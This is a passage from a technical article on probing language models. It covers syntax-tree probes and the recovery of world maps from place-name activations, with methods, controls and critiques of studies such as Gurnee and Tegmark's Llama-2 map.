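The average is over pairs of links. The last term is 1 if both links have the same type and 0 otherwise, so training makes links of the same type parallel and links of different types perpendicular. To classify a new link, the probe finds the type whose average direction is closest to the link's direction. Whether the link points with or against that average determines which of the two words is the head.

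The researchers scored link types by AUC, the chance that two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types. Guessing would score 50%.

| Vectors compared | AUC for link type |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Raw vectors, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50% |

The raw vectors scored higher than the structural probe, so fitting tree distances removed some information about link types. Adding angles didn't improve UUAS. When the researchers counted a link as correct only if its type and direction were also right, the polar probe scored 70.2% on the larger BERT, 60.6% on Mistral-7B and 62.9% on Llama-2. The Llama-2 score was nearly double the structural probe's.

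The untrained model's 50% is lower than one might expect. An untrained model still gives each word its own vector, and knowing that one of two linked words is "the" is usually enough to identify the link. The probe may have failed to train on these vectors, which would make the untrained model a weak control.

The two penalties also conflict. As the previous section explained, squared distances match a tree exactly only if all its links are perpendicular, but the polar probe is trained to make links of the same type parallel. In "A big brown dog barked", both adjectives depend on "dog" in the same way. If their links have length 1 and the same direction, "big" and "brown" are at the same point. The spanning tree then wrongly joins the adjectives to each other and only one of them to "dog".

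A polar probe can therefore only compromise between the two aims. Its UUAS shows that the compromise does little harm in practice, but the 2024 paper's conclusion that such coordinates fully represent syntactic trees is too strong. Adding angles to a picture is still useful because a reader can check whether all subject links point the same way. But a plane can hold only two mutually perpendicular directions, so a picture with more than two types of link must distort some of the angles.

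### Whose grammar is it?

Linguists disagree about how to draw dependency trees. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the conversion rules used for the Penn Treebank link "keys" to "to", while Universal Dependencies, a more recent scheme designed for many languages, links "keys" directly to "cabinet". Both schemes link "to" with "cabinet", and they agree on the other four links. A probe that reproduced the first tree perfectly would therefore get five out of six links right, or 83%, when scored against the second. The rule that joins neighbouring words would score 67% against the first tree and 50% against the second.

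Kulmizev and colleagues (2020) compared Universal Dependencies with a variant that treats function words such as prepositions as heads. Probes on BERT and ELMo in many languages generally matched Universal Dependencies better, though how much better depended on the shape of the trees. The two schemes produce trees of different shapes, and some shapes may be easier for a probe to fit, so the better match doesn't necessarily mean that the models' representations are closer to Universal Dependencies.

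Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) found that the directions a probe uses in multilingual BERT are partly shared between languages, so a probe trained on one language can recover trees in another. This is good evidence that the probe has not just memorised words, because the second language has mostly different ones. It is weaker evidence for a universal grammar inside the model, because some of the agreement between languages comes from the annotation. Universal Dependencies annotators are instructed to treat similar constructions alike in every language.

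Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for grammatical structure that these trees omit. They took the idea of a phase from Noam Chomsky's minimalist theory of grammar. A phase is a part of the sentence that the grammar completes and then largely closes off, and a clause with a tensed verb is one example. They compared three kinds of question:

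- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

By their analysis, the inner subject ("him" or "he") and its verb ("eat" or "ate") are one link apart in the "see", "expect" and "think" questions. They trained probes on Universal Dependencies trees and applied them to 1,000 sets of these questions in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In most layers of every model, the measured distance between inner subject and verb was longer in the "expect" questions than in the "see" questions, and shorter in the "think" questions than in the "see" questions. The differences were typically about 0.1 to 0.3, on distances of around 2 to 3.

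The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, given the bias towards neighbouring words, but not the shorter one, because the inner subject and verb are neighbours in both the "see" and "think" questions. Chen and Chin suggest that words within one completed phase have more similar vectors. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that "he ate" is a matching subject and tensed verb while "him eat" is not.

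A control experiment used "expect" in both types of clause, as in "What did she expect he ate?" The distance was still shorter with "he ate" than with "him to eat" in all 13 models, but the word "to" alone could produce this difference. In four of the models, the typical distance for "he ate" was slightly longer than for the "see" questions, so the control doesn't reproduce the most surprising part of the result. In another experiment, Chen and Chin swapped the main verb's vector inside the model, and the distances changed as predicted in eight of the 13 models.

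The probes' training trees may also explain more than Chen and Chin allow. Universal Dependencies usually treats "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", which puts "him" and "eat" two links apart. Chen and Chin mention this analysis in a footnote and argue that their design needs only a constant distance across the questions. But "he" and "ate" in "he ate" are one link apart under any common analysis. If the training trees treat "him" as an object, the probes have learned to place "him" farther from "eat" than "he" from "ate", and phases aren't needed to explain the difference. The researchers checked the distances with an automatic parser, but looking up how the training treebank annotates such sentences would be more convincing.

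The UUAS of Chen and Chin's probes peaked between 56% and 67%, depending on the model. These scores do not establish that models from 2025 represent grammar worse than BERT did in 2018. All the scores below are for linear structural probes on English.

| Study | Model | Treebank | UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | BERT-large, layer 16 | Penn Treebank | 81.7% |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | BERT-base, best layer | Penn Treebank | 81.5% |
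| Vigneaux and colleagues | GPT-J, best layer | Penn Treebank | 78.3% |
| White and colleagues | Multilingual BERT, last layer | Universal Dependencies | 58.0% |
| Chen and Chin | 13 models, best layers | Universal Dependencies (web text) | 56–67% |

The treebanks differ in their texts, their conventions and the share of links that join neighbouring words. The studies also use different layers and different numbers of training sentences. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same sentences and trees, with the same treatment of punctuation and the same training procedure.

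### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, since a failure there makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Score the rule that joins neighbouring words on the same held-out sentences, and use it to calculate the minimum share of longer links that the probe must have found. A share near zero counts against the tree, however good the total looks.
2. Train the same probe on the model's context-free vectors and on an untrained copy of the model. If either comes within a few points of the trained model, training has contributed little to the tree.
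3. Train the probe on random trees built from fixed points for each word. A score close to that for real trees means that the probe could be memorising words.
4. Use sentences with a misleading noun beside the verb. If the verb joins the nearer noun just as often when only the true subject agrees with it, the probe is probably measuring closeness.
5. Replace the words with senseless real ones, then with invented ones. A fall to the level of the untrained model on the senseless real words counts heavily against syntax. The same fall on invented words alone is ambiguous.
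6. Train B again with the parser's loss. If the true links appear only then, the vectors identify which words are linked, but the claim that distances follow the whole tree fails.
7. Repeat the test with a second set of grammatical conventions and its own neighbour baseline. If both do equally well, the vectors don't favour either school's grammar, and only the links on which the two agree have good support.

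## Recovering a world map from place names

A recovered map is easier to score than a recovered syntax tree, because the locations of cities are known but linguists disagree about how to draw the trees. Rough maps are also easy to recover, and researchers were drawing them from newspaper text well before large language models existed.

### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, placed 50 large US cities in two dimensions using only articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. For each newspaper, they counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph and compressed the counts into vectors of 300 numbers, a method known as latent semantic analysis. As with Word2Vec, two cities can get similar vectors even if their names never occur together.

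They then calculated the similarity of every pair of cities and applied multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method for finding positions whose distances match a table of dissimilarities. Like t-SNE, the program moves the dots step by step to reduce a mismatch. One common measure of mismatch is stress:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\delta_{ij}-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}}$$

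Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity of cities i and j, rescaled to be comparable with distances on the plane, and $y_i$ is the position of city i. The stress was between 0.32 and 0.35 for the three newspapers, so the typical mismatch was about a third of the typical distance. Much of the similarity between cities was evidently unrelated to location. "New York" and "New Orleans" had a similarity of 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1, presumably because both contain "New", and "New York" was also fairly similar to "a new car" (0.46).

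MDS uses no coordinates, so the layout can come out at any angle and size, or as a mirror image, with exactly the same stress. To compare it with the real map, Louwerse and Zwaan used bidimensional regression. In its simplest form, this method finds the shift, rotation and scaling that bring the dots as close as possible to their true positions. If a city is at (u, v) in the layout, its predicted longitude and latitude are

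$$\hat x=a_1+b_1u-b_2v,\qquad \hat y=a_2+b_2u+b_1v$$

The alignment fits only four numbers to 100 true coordinates, so it can do little to create a map that wasn't already there. But the correlations with the real map were modest. The last row of the table shows the results for 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a sheet of paper with two axes but no borders.

| Source of the map | Longitude | Latitude | Both together |
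|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Students | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

If someone shuffled the city names among the dots, the squared correlation for both coordinates together would average 1/49, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. The layouts for all three newspapers had higher correlations than that, but the best one accounted for only 28% of the variance in the cities' positions.

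Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, which could make cities in the same state look similar. To rule this out, Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis with a trillion words of general text, counting only how often two city names occurred within five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32, so the result doesn't depend on the newspaper format.

### Early probes

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard trained probes on vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with Word2Vec for comparison. The vectors represented 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They trained the probes to predict a place's coordinates, its population, and whether two countries share a border.

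For the contextual models, Liétard and colleagues put each name into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the vectors of the name's pieces over the last four layers. Linear probes missed the true location of held-out cities by an average of 3,077 km for the larger BERT and 4,498 km for GPT-2, compared with about 7,000 km when the coordinates were shuffled. Word2Vec had the smallest error, 2,612 km, with a small neural network as the probe. Results on the border task looked much better, with 81% to 87% of answers correct, compared with about 50% for shuffled answers. But a model can encode which countries share a border without placing them correctly overall, so the researchers put more weight on the coordinates. They concluded that the models had learned only limited geography, though larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had learned more than smaller ones.

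Some of their choices probably made the errors larger. They set the linear probe's penalty partly to save training time and did not tune it for accuracy. They also averaged the vectors for the words in a name. GPT-2, like Llama-2, reads from left to right, so the vector for "Francisco" can reflect both words in "San Francisco", while the vector for "San" can't. Averaging the two therefore loses some of the information in the better vector. Gurnee and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the small size of the models, the largest of which had about 345 million parameters, roughly 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2.

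### The Llama-2 map

Gurnee and Tegmark took the names and coordinates of cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. They kept places whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, which left 39,585. They ran each name through Llama-2 on its own and saved the vector of the name's last token at every layer.

For each layer, they stacked the training places' vectors into a table A, with one row per place, and the coordinates into a table Y with two columns. The probe is a matrix W of weights, fitted by ridge regression:

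$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\;\lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error on the training places. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. To choose the penalty's strength λ, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one training place at a time and checked how well a probe fitted to the others predicted its location. The map shows the held-out places' vectors multiplied by $\hat W$.

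They repeated the procedure with 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The table gives R² on held-out places, with every probe trained on a layer 60% of the way through the model.

| Places | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

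The scores rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Barenholtz repeated the world experiment on the 7B model in 2026 and got 0.87, so the main result is reproducible.

The non-linear probe, a network with 256 hidden units, improved R² on world places by only 0.015 to 0.02, which Gurnee and Tegmark interpret as strong evidence that location is represented linearly. However, an increase from 0.911 to 0.926 removes about a sixth of the remaining error. The choice of probe can matter more in smaller models. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) consistently got better maps from non-linear probes on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, which have 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters.

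Gurnee and Tegmark see the 70B model's improvement on New York as a hint that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. The score of 0.36 is weak support, because Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37) without a language model, by predicting the same coordinates from short strings of letters in the names. Many of the names contain a borough or a number that indicates the rough location.

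### Choices that change the map

Two researchers using the same model can get quite different maps, partly because of the wording around the place names. Asking Llama-2-70B for a place's latitude and longitude before taking the vector made almost no difference to the score. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered it considerably, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing the names in capitals also lowered it, though less, and they suspect that capitals make it harder for the model to assemble a name from its tokens.

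A place's name can indicate where it is. About a quarter of the world dataset's entries originally ended in a state or province, like "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token wouldn't be the name of a state. This removes the most obvious shortcut, but the last token's vector can still contain information from "Iowa", and the probe can learn where Iowa is from other places in the training set. Chen and colleagues strengthened this hint by adding the district to every city's name, as in "London, Ontario", and averaging the vectors of all the tokens.

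The choice of layer matters little in the second half of Llama-2. Picking the layer that does best on the test places inflates the score. To avoid this, one can use a fixed depth, as in the table above, or choose the layer using part of the training data, as Barenholtz did.

The penalty shrinks the map. If a probe has one input whose squared values add up to 100 over the training places, a λ of 25 multiplies its weight by 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, so every prediction moves a fifth of the way towards the average location. Maps shrink even without a penalty, because in ordinary regression the variance of the predictions is R² times the variance of the true values. At an R² of 0.36, a map of New York would be about 60% of its real width. Continents that look squeezed towards the centre are therefore a normal sign of uncertain predictions and don't show how the model represents distance.

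Using English Wikipedia skews the choice of places towards English-speaking countries. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country. Because the probe minimises the total error over all places, well-covered countries have more influence on the weights. The page-view threshold also removes obscure places, which are likely to be harder to locate. Louwerse and Zwaan similarly found that cities mentioned frequently in the *Wall Street Journal* fitted the real map better than rarely mentioned ones, although the most frequent group had only five cities.

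The choice of places determines the map's outline. Most of the places are on land, so their true coordinates trace the coastlines when plotted, and a probe that scattered each place roughly within the right country would still produce recognisable continents. Drawing a line from each prediction to the true location, as in the Llama-3 reconstruction described below, makes the errors much easier to judge.

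The test split can also leak answers. Several New York entries may be buildings in one complex, such as a university, so Gurnee and Tegmark put each complex entirely in either the training set or the test set. They had no similar rule for neighbouring towns in their main world split. Holding out whole countries is a much harder test, which the next section covers.

### A flat map or a globe

Latitude and longitude are an awkward target for a probe because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees at the 180th meridian. Two villages in Fiji at latitude −17, with longitudes 179.9 and −179.9, would be 21 km apart, but their longitudes would differ by 359.8 degrees. If the probe can't tell the villages apart, the prediction with the smallest squared error is longitude 0, in the South Atlantic. A one-degree error in longitude is also about 111 km at the equator but 56 km at the latitude of Oslo,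 and the regression penalizes both equally.

This can make a good representation look poor. Suppose places are spread evenly around the equator and their vectors encode the longitude θ exactly, as cos θ and sin θ. The best linear prediction of θ, in radians, is 2 sin θ. Its variance is 2, while the variance of θ is π²/3, or 3.29, so R² is only 0.61. R² would fall much less for real places, since few are near the date line, but the effect may explain part of the non-linear probe's advantage.

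Chen and colleagues kept latitude and longitude as the outputs but trained the probe to minimise the distance along the Earth's surface. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, this distance is

$$2r\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2}+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\Delta\theta}{2}}$$

where r is the Earth's radius and Δφ and Δθ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The formula gives the correct 21 km for the Fijian villages. On GPT-Neo, probes trained this way produced maps with clearly separate countries. With squared error in degrees, the countries were shapeless blobs, and China and Japan overlapped.

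Chen and colleagues suggest that the better map is even more conclusive evidence of a spatial world model inside GPT-Neo. But both maps used the same vectors, so the improvement comes from how the probe was trained. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because they calculated the squared-error probe exactly, with no penalty on large weights, but trained the other step by step, which often limits overfitting.

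Another solution is to predict a point in three dimensions:

$$(x,y,z)=(\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\;\cos\varphi\sin\theta,\;\sin\varphi)$$

These coordinates have no cut, so the two villages are almost the same point. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) fitted linear probes to this target, using places from Gurnee and Tegmark and vectors taken 70% of the way through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a held-out 20% of the places, the average distance between the true and predicted points was 535 miles (861 km), measured straight through the Earth. For two points on the surface this far apart, the distance along the surface is less than a kilometre longer. But the predictions need not lie on the surface. A prediction partway between two distant places lies inside the Earth, and its error then includes its depth.

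The average error of 535 miles also depends on a filter. jacob_drori first asked the model which country each of about 40,000 places was in, and dropped the roughly 7,000 it got wrong. This is reasonable for studying how a model represents places it knows. But a place whose country the model gets wrong is likely to have a large error on the map, so the filter removes many of the worst cases. If the dropped places had an average error of 2,000 miles, for example, including them would raise the overall average to about 790.

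The filter also makes it harder to rule out the alternative described in the first section, that the model represents only which country each place is in and the probe learns where the countries are. The filter keeps only places whose country the model can name, so such a probe would do especially well on the filtered data.

jacob_drori made both a flat map and a globe from the same kind of Llama-3 vectors, using flat targets for one and round targets for the other. The vectors clearly contain enough information to locate places, but the shape came from the choice of target. MDS leaves the shape more open because it fixes only the number of dimensions, which is one reason Louwerse and Zwaan's blurry layouts are still interesting.

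### R², kilometres and proximity

R² measures error relative to how spread out the places are, so scores for different regions aren't comparable. The spreads in this table are invented round numbers. The typical error is the spread multiplied by √(1 − R²).

| Map | Invented spread | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 7,000 km | 0.91 | 2,100 km |
| United States | 1,500 km | 0.86 | 560 km |
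| New York City | 10 km | 0.36 | 8 km |

The map with the worst R² has by far the smallest errors in kilometres. A probe that put every New York address at the centre of the city would have an R² of zero, even though it would be off by only about 10 km.

R² also squares the errors, so a few very bad predictions can dominate it. If one probe misses four places by 1,000 km each, and another gets three exactly right but misses the fourth by 2,000 km, their total squared errors are equal, but their median errors are 1,000 km and zero. Similarly, in Barenholtz's experiments, the language model Pythia-2.8B and a set of static vectors for Wikipedia articles both had an R² of about 0.79, but their median errors were 1,192 km and 2,448 km. For Llama-2-7B, with an R² of about 0.9, the median error was 758 km, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. That is accurate enough to show continents, but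 much too coarse to show most borders in Europe.

An error of 500 km matters more on the US East Coast than in Siberia, so Gurnee and Tegmark also report a proximity error. For Boston, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Boston than Boston's own predicted position is. If 30 of 1,000 predicted places are closer, Boston's proximity error is 0.03. Zero is perfect, and random predictions average 0.5.

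Averaged by country, the proximity error was 0.071 for Llama-2-7B, 0.068 for 13B and 0.071 for 70B, so the largest model's world map was no better than the smallest's on this measure, even though its R² was higher. The two scores can differ because they weight places differently. Averaging by country gives Luxembourg as much influence as the United States. On New York, however, the proximity error fell with model size, from 0.331 to 0.262. A published map should ideally come with its R², median error in kilometres and proximity error, because a map can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

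### Newer models

Llama-2 is now far behind current models, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the 39,585-place experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The globe made from Llama-3 in 2024 is the closest to an update, and Barenholtz's 2026 study used Llama-2 and the older Pythia. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still relies on Gurnee and Tegmark for the claim that language models store latitude and longitude internally.

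*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a non-linear probe accurately recovered the coordinates of held-out places from a model specially trained on descriptions of local spatial relations. This provides little evidence about models trained on ordinary text. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma models on descriptions of locations within Los Angeles. Before any special training, clusters of the models' vectors were scattered almost at random over the city. This fits the poor New York scores, although the task was different. Training the models to use location reduced the probes' errors.

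Researchers can also question a model directly. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well 14 models could associate coordinates with places. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81% of the time and the city 13% of the time, while Gemini-2.5-Pro managed 97% and 23%. Newer models also seem to be much better at countries than at cities, but their answers don't show how their vectors are arranged. That requires access to the activations, which outside researchers generally have only for models with published weights. Repeating the experiment on those models would be fairly easy, because Gurnee and Tegmark released their data and code.

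## Checking a recovered map

A high score on held-out places shows that the probe didn't just memorise its training data. But Llama-2 could still represent only which country a place is in, with the probe supplying the countries' positions. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own map, and they expect the model to contain such country representations.

### A good map from country marks alone

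Suppose a model's vector for a place has one number per country, 1 if the place is in that country and 0 if it isn't. Every French place has the vector (1, 0, 0), every Egyptian place (0, 1, 0) and every Peruvian place (0, 0, 1). In this space, France is equally far from Egypt and Peru.

A probe trained on many places from each country would still learn roughly "latitude = 46a + 27b − 10c", because the three countries are centred at latitudes 46, 27 and −10. The third column of the table shows its predictions for six held-out cities.

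| Held-out city | True latitude | Country marks only | Countries upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | 51 | 46 | 45 |
| Marseille | 43 | 46 | 47 |
| Alexandria | 31 | 27 | 26 |
| Aswan | 24 | 27 | 28 |
| Piura | −5 | −10 | −11 |
| Arequipa | −16 | −10 | −9 |
| **R²** | | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Country marks alone reach an R² of 0.97, which is higher than any Llama-2 model's score on the world map. If someone had swapped the coordinates of France and Peru in the training data, the probe would have put France in South America just as accurately. The last column uses an invented map on which each country is upside down, with Marseille north of Lille. Its R² is still 0.95, because coordinates vary much more between these countries than within them.

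### Leaving out whole countries

A probe that relies only on country marks should fail on a country that wasn't in the training data. For example, the vectors could have three numbers that mark France, Egypt and Peru, and a fourth that marks Kenya, which is left out of training. The fourth number is 0 for every training place, so a probe with a penalty on large weights gives it a weight of zero. The probe then predicts the average location of the training places for every place in Kenya. With equally many training places from France, Egypt and Peru, that average is 21° north and 15° west, in Mauritania.

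Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained a series of probes, each with one country left out, and tested each on the missing country. They did the same with US states and New York boroughs. The table gives the average proximity error (lower is better).

| Map and region left out | Model | Usual split | Region left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, one country | 7B | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| World, one country | 70B | 0.071 | 0.164 |
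| United States, one state | 7B | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| United States, one state | 70B | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City, one borough | 7B | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| New York City, one borough | 70B | 0.262 | 0.433 |

On the world map, the error more than doubles but stays well below 0.5, the value for random predictions. A model ten times larger does only slightly better on missing countries.

Random predictions are easy to beat, though. A probe that had only country marks would do so by putting a missing country near the middle of the map. If places filled a round map evenly, always guessing the middle would give a proximity error of about 0.3. Llama-2's 0.164 is clearly better than that. The 0.433 for New York is not, although guessing the middle would give a somewhat higher error there, because the probe would use the middle of the other four boroughs instead of the middle of the whole city. The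 New York result therefore shows little sign of a city map that extends to a borough missing from the training data.

When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the countries left out of the probe's training, most were in the right direction from the average location of the training places but at the wrong distance. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert that layout to latitude and longitude. They also concede that a hierarchy of marks could explain the result, if some marks cover areas that don't follow country borders.

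Suppose each vector in the invented example also has a continent mark, so that Kenya shares one with Egypt. A probe with a very small penalty splits Egypt's displacement from the average equally between the Egyptian mark and the African one, because the penalty is smaller for two medium weights than for one large weight. Kenya gets only the African half, so the probe places it at 24° north and 8° east, in southern Algeria. That is roughly the right direction from the average but much too short a distance. With more African countries in training, the African mark would take a larger share, and Kenya would end up closer to the middle of Africa. Country and continent marks can therefore produce the pattern that Gurnee and Tegmark saw, even if the vectors contain no map.

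### Other types of place and narrower probes

A second objection is that the model might represent the latitude of cities along one direction and the latitude of lakes along another, and that the probe adds the two. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one type of place at a time when training the probe. They never left out populated places, which make up most of the world dataset. For Llama-2-70B, the average proximity error on the world map rose from 0.113 to 0.147.

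A probe trained without any examples of one type of place can still locate most places of that type. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use separate directions for each type. It doesn't test whether the model marks each place's country, because a lake and a town in France would share the same mark.

Gurnee and Tegmark also limited how much the probe could memorise. They projected the vectors onto the leading principal components and trained new probes on those, which reduced the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The first several components mainly separated types of place, so they gave a probe little information about location. As Gurnee and Tegmark added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose much faster than R², which means the probe put places in roughly the right order before it predicted their coordinates accurately. They interpret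 this gap as further evidence that the model represents space, and that the probe needs its extra weights to convert one coordinate system into another.

Barenholtz found that 300 principal components were enough for an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude on Llama-2-7B, close to the full probe's 0.88 for both. But the test data has 273 country labels, so 300 dimensions leave room for a separate mark for each country. A dozen components don't, so a good rank correlation with so few would be harder to explain by unrelated marks. It could still come from marks that are similar within a region, because PCA turns gradually fading similarity into smooth, map-like components.

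A sharper control would retrain the probe on a scrambled world map, with each country moved to another country's position but its internal layout kept. If the vectors identify countries but contain nothing about how they are arranged, the probe will do as well on the scrambled map as on the real one. The gap between the two scores measures how much of the countries' arrangement is in the vectors. It should be most informative when the probe uses too few components to place every country separately.

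Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, build an axis without fitting any weights. They choose pairs of seed examples from opposite ends of a scale, subtract one embedding from the other in each pair, and add up the differences. A text's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that axis. They report that the scores recover meaningful geographic structure with embeddings from commercial models such as OpenAI's ada-002.

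An axis made from a few seeds can't store the positions of 200 countries, so it avoids the original objection. But eastern and western seeds also differ in language, religion and much else, so an axis from New York to Tokyo might rank places by how often Asian names occur near them. Feuerstein and colleagues' experiments on dates in news articles included a control with randomly chosen seeds, which should give a correlation near zero. The same control for places would rule out luck, but it wouldn't show whether the axis reflects geography or culture.

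### The same places without a language model

Barenholtz asked more directly how good a map static vectors alone can produce. MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, a post from his laboratory, gives an early answer that is still in circulation. It reports R² values of 0.71 to 0.87, which would put static vectors close to Llama-2.

Those values come from the first version of his paper, which used 100 world cities and kept about 20 of them for testing. With about 80 training cities and 300 numbers per vector, the probe had more weights than places to fit, and only the penalty prevented a perfect fit. The range also leaves out Word2Vec's 0.66 for latitude. The revised version uses Gurnee and Tegmark's places and their training and test split. Barenholtz notes there that he has also removed an analysis of 272 cities from an earlier version.

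On the larger dataset, averaged static word vectors reach only 0.50 to 0.59, as reported in the first section. Part of the gap with Llama-2 might be due to names. The vectors for "San" and "José" have the same average whether the city is in California or Costa Rica, while a language model can combine the pieces of a name into a more specific representation. Barenholtz tested this in two ways.

First, he averaged Llama-2's own vectors for all the tokens in each name, before any layer had processed them. R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static vectors. Most of the rise to 0.88 therefore comes from processing in the layers, not from having access to every token in the name.

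Second, he used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns static vectors for Wikipedia's entries as well as for words. San José in Costa Rica and San Jose in California therefore have separate entity vectors. The table compares the representations on 5,984 held-out places that have an entity vector.

| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
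| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

When the researcher supplies the identity of each place, static entity vectors, which encode fixed word associations, match Pythia-2.8B on R² and score 0.11 lower than Llama-2-7B. The size of that gap is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.24. The static vectors put most places in the right part of the globe, but Llama-2 is much more precise, with a median error less than a third of theirs.

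About 89% of the places have an entity vector, and their coordinates are easier to predict from every representation. For places without one, Llama-2's R² falls to 0.70 for latitude and 0.71 for longitude, and GloVe's falls to 0.34 and 0.28. The comparison between representations is fair, but the table's scores are higher than they would be for the whole dataset.

### Order within countries

To test how well a probe could predict coordinates from the country alone, Barenholtz assigned each held-out place the average coordinates of the training places in its true country. This country-mean rule has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

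The rule is given the correct country for every place, whereas a probe has to extract it from the vector, so comparing their scores directly would be unfair. The rule shows the highest score that information about countries alone could produce, which is 0.96. Llama-2-7B's 0.88 could therefore come entirely from somewhat imperfect information about countries, and so could the 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for the largest model.

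The within-country correlation measures how well a map positions places within their countries, which the rule leaves out. It is computed by subtracting the country's average from each place's true and predicted coordinates, then correlating the differences over all places. The correlation is undefined for a map that puts every city at its country's centre, because all the predicted differences are zero. The upside-down map in the first table scores −0.98, despite its R² of 0.95.

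On 6,690 held-out places, Llama-2-7B's within-country correlation is 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Pythia's is 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe's is 0.06 and 0.05. Barenholtz then replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all of the map's information about positions within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

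The way the probe is fitted partly explains these low correlations. The probe minimises the total squared error, and differences between countries account for 96% to 97% of the variance, so ordering places correctly within countries does little to reduce that error. If the directions that separate countries also vary for unrelated reasons within a country, fitting the probe will improve positions overall but leave some places within the country out of order.

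To get around this, Barenholtz removed the country information from the vectors. He gave each country its own column of zeros and ones, used linear regression to predict Llama-2's vectors from these columns, and subtracted the predictions. A probe trained on what remained had an R² of about zero, since the vectors no longer distinguished France from Peru. But within countries, its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with true latitude and 0.53 with true longitude. For latitude, the new probe accounted for about 30% of the variation within countries (the square of 0.55), compared with 12% for the original.

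This is some of the best evidence for a finer map, because country marks can't produce it, though marks for provinces or regions could. Barenholtz next removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond the country, and the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing a random part with the same variance instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Some of the order within countries is therefore also present in word associations, but most of it remains after they are removed, at least when the removal is linear.

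Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the United States supports the same conclusion. Its probe was trained only on American places, so it scored well without help from a country mark. A similar objection applies to states, since the probe could have relied on marks for the 48 states instead. Holding out whole states raised the proximity error from 0.121 to 0.188 for the largest model, a much smaller increase than holding out countries caused. That fits a map with some continuity across state lines, though marks for regions such as New England would also help the probe locate places in a held-out state.

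### Leaving out a continent

A country left out of the training data usually has neighbours still in it, which make its location easier to predict. Barenholtz removed this help by leaving out one whole region at a time (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania). He then pooled the predictions for all five regions and calculated R² once for each coordinate.

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude |
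|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 |
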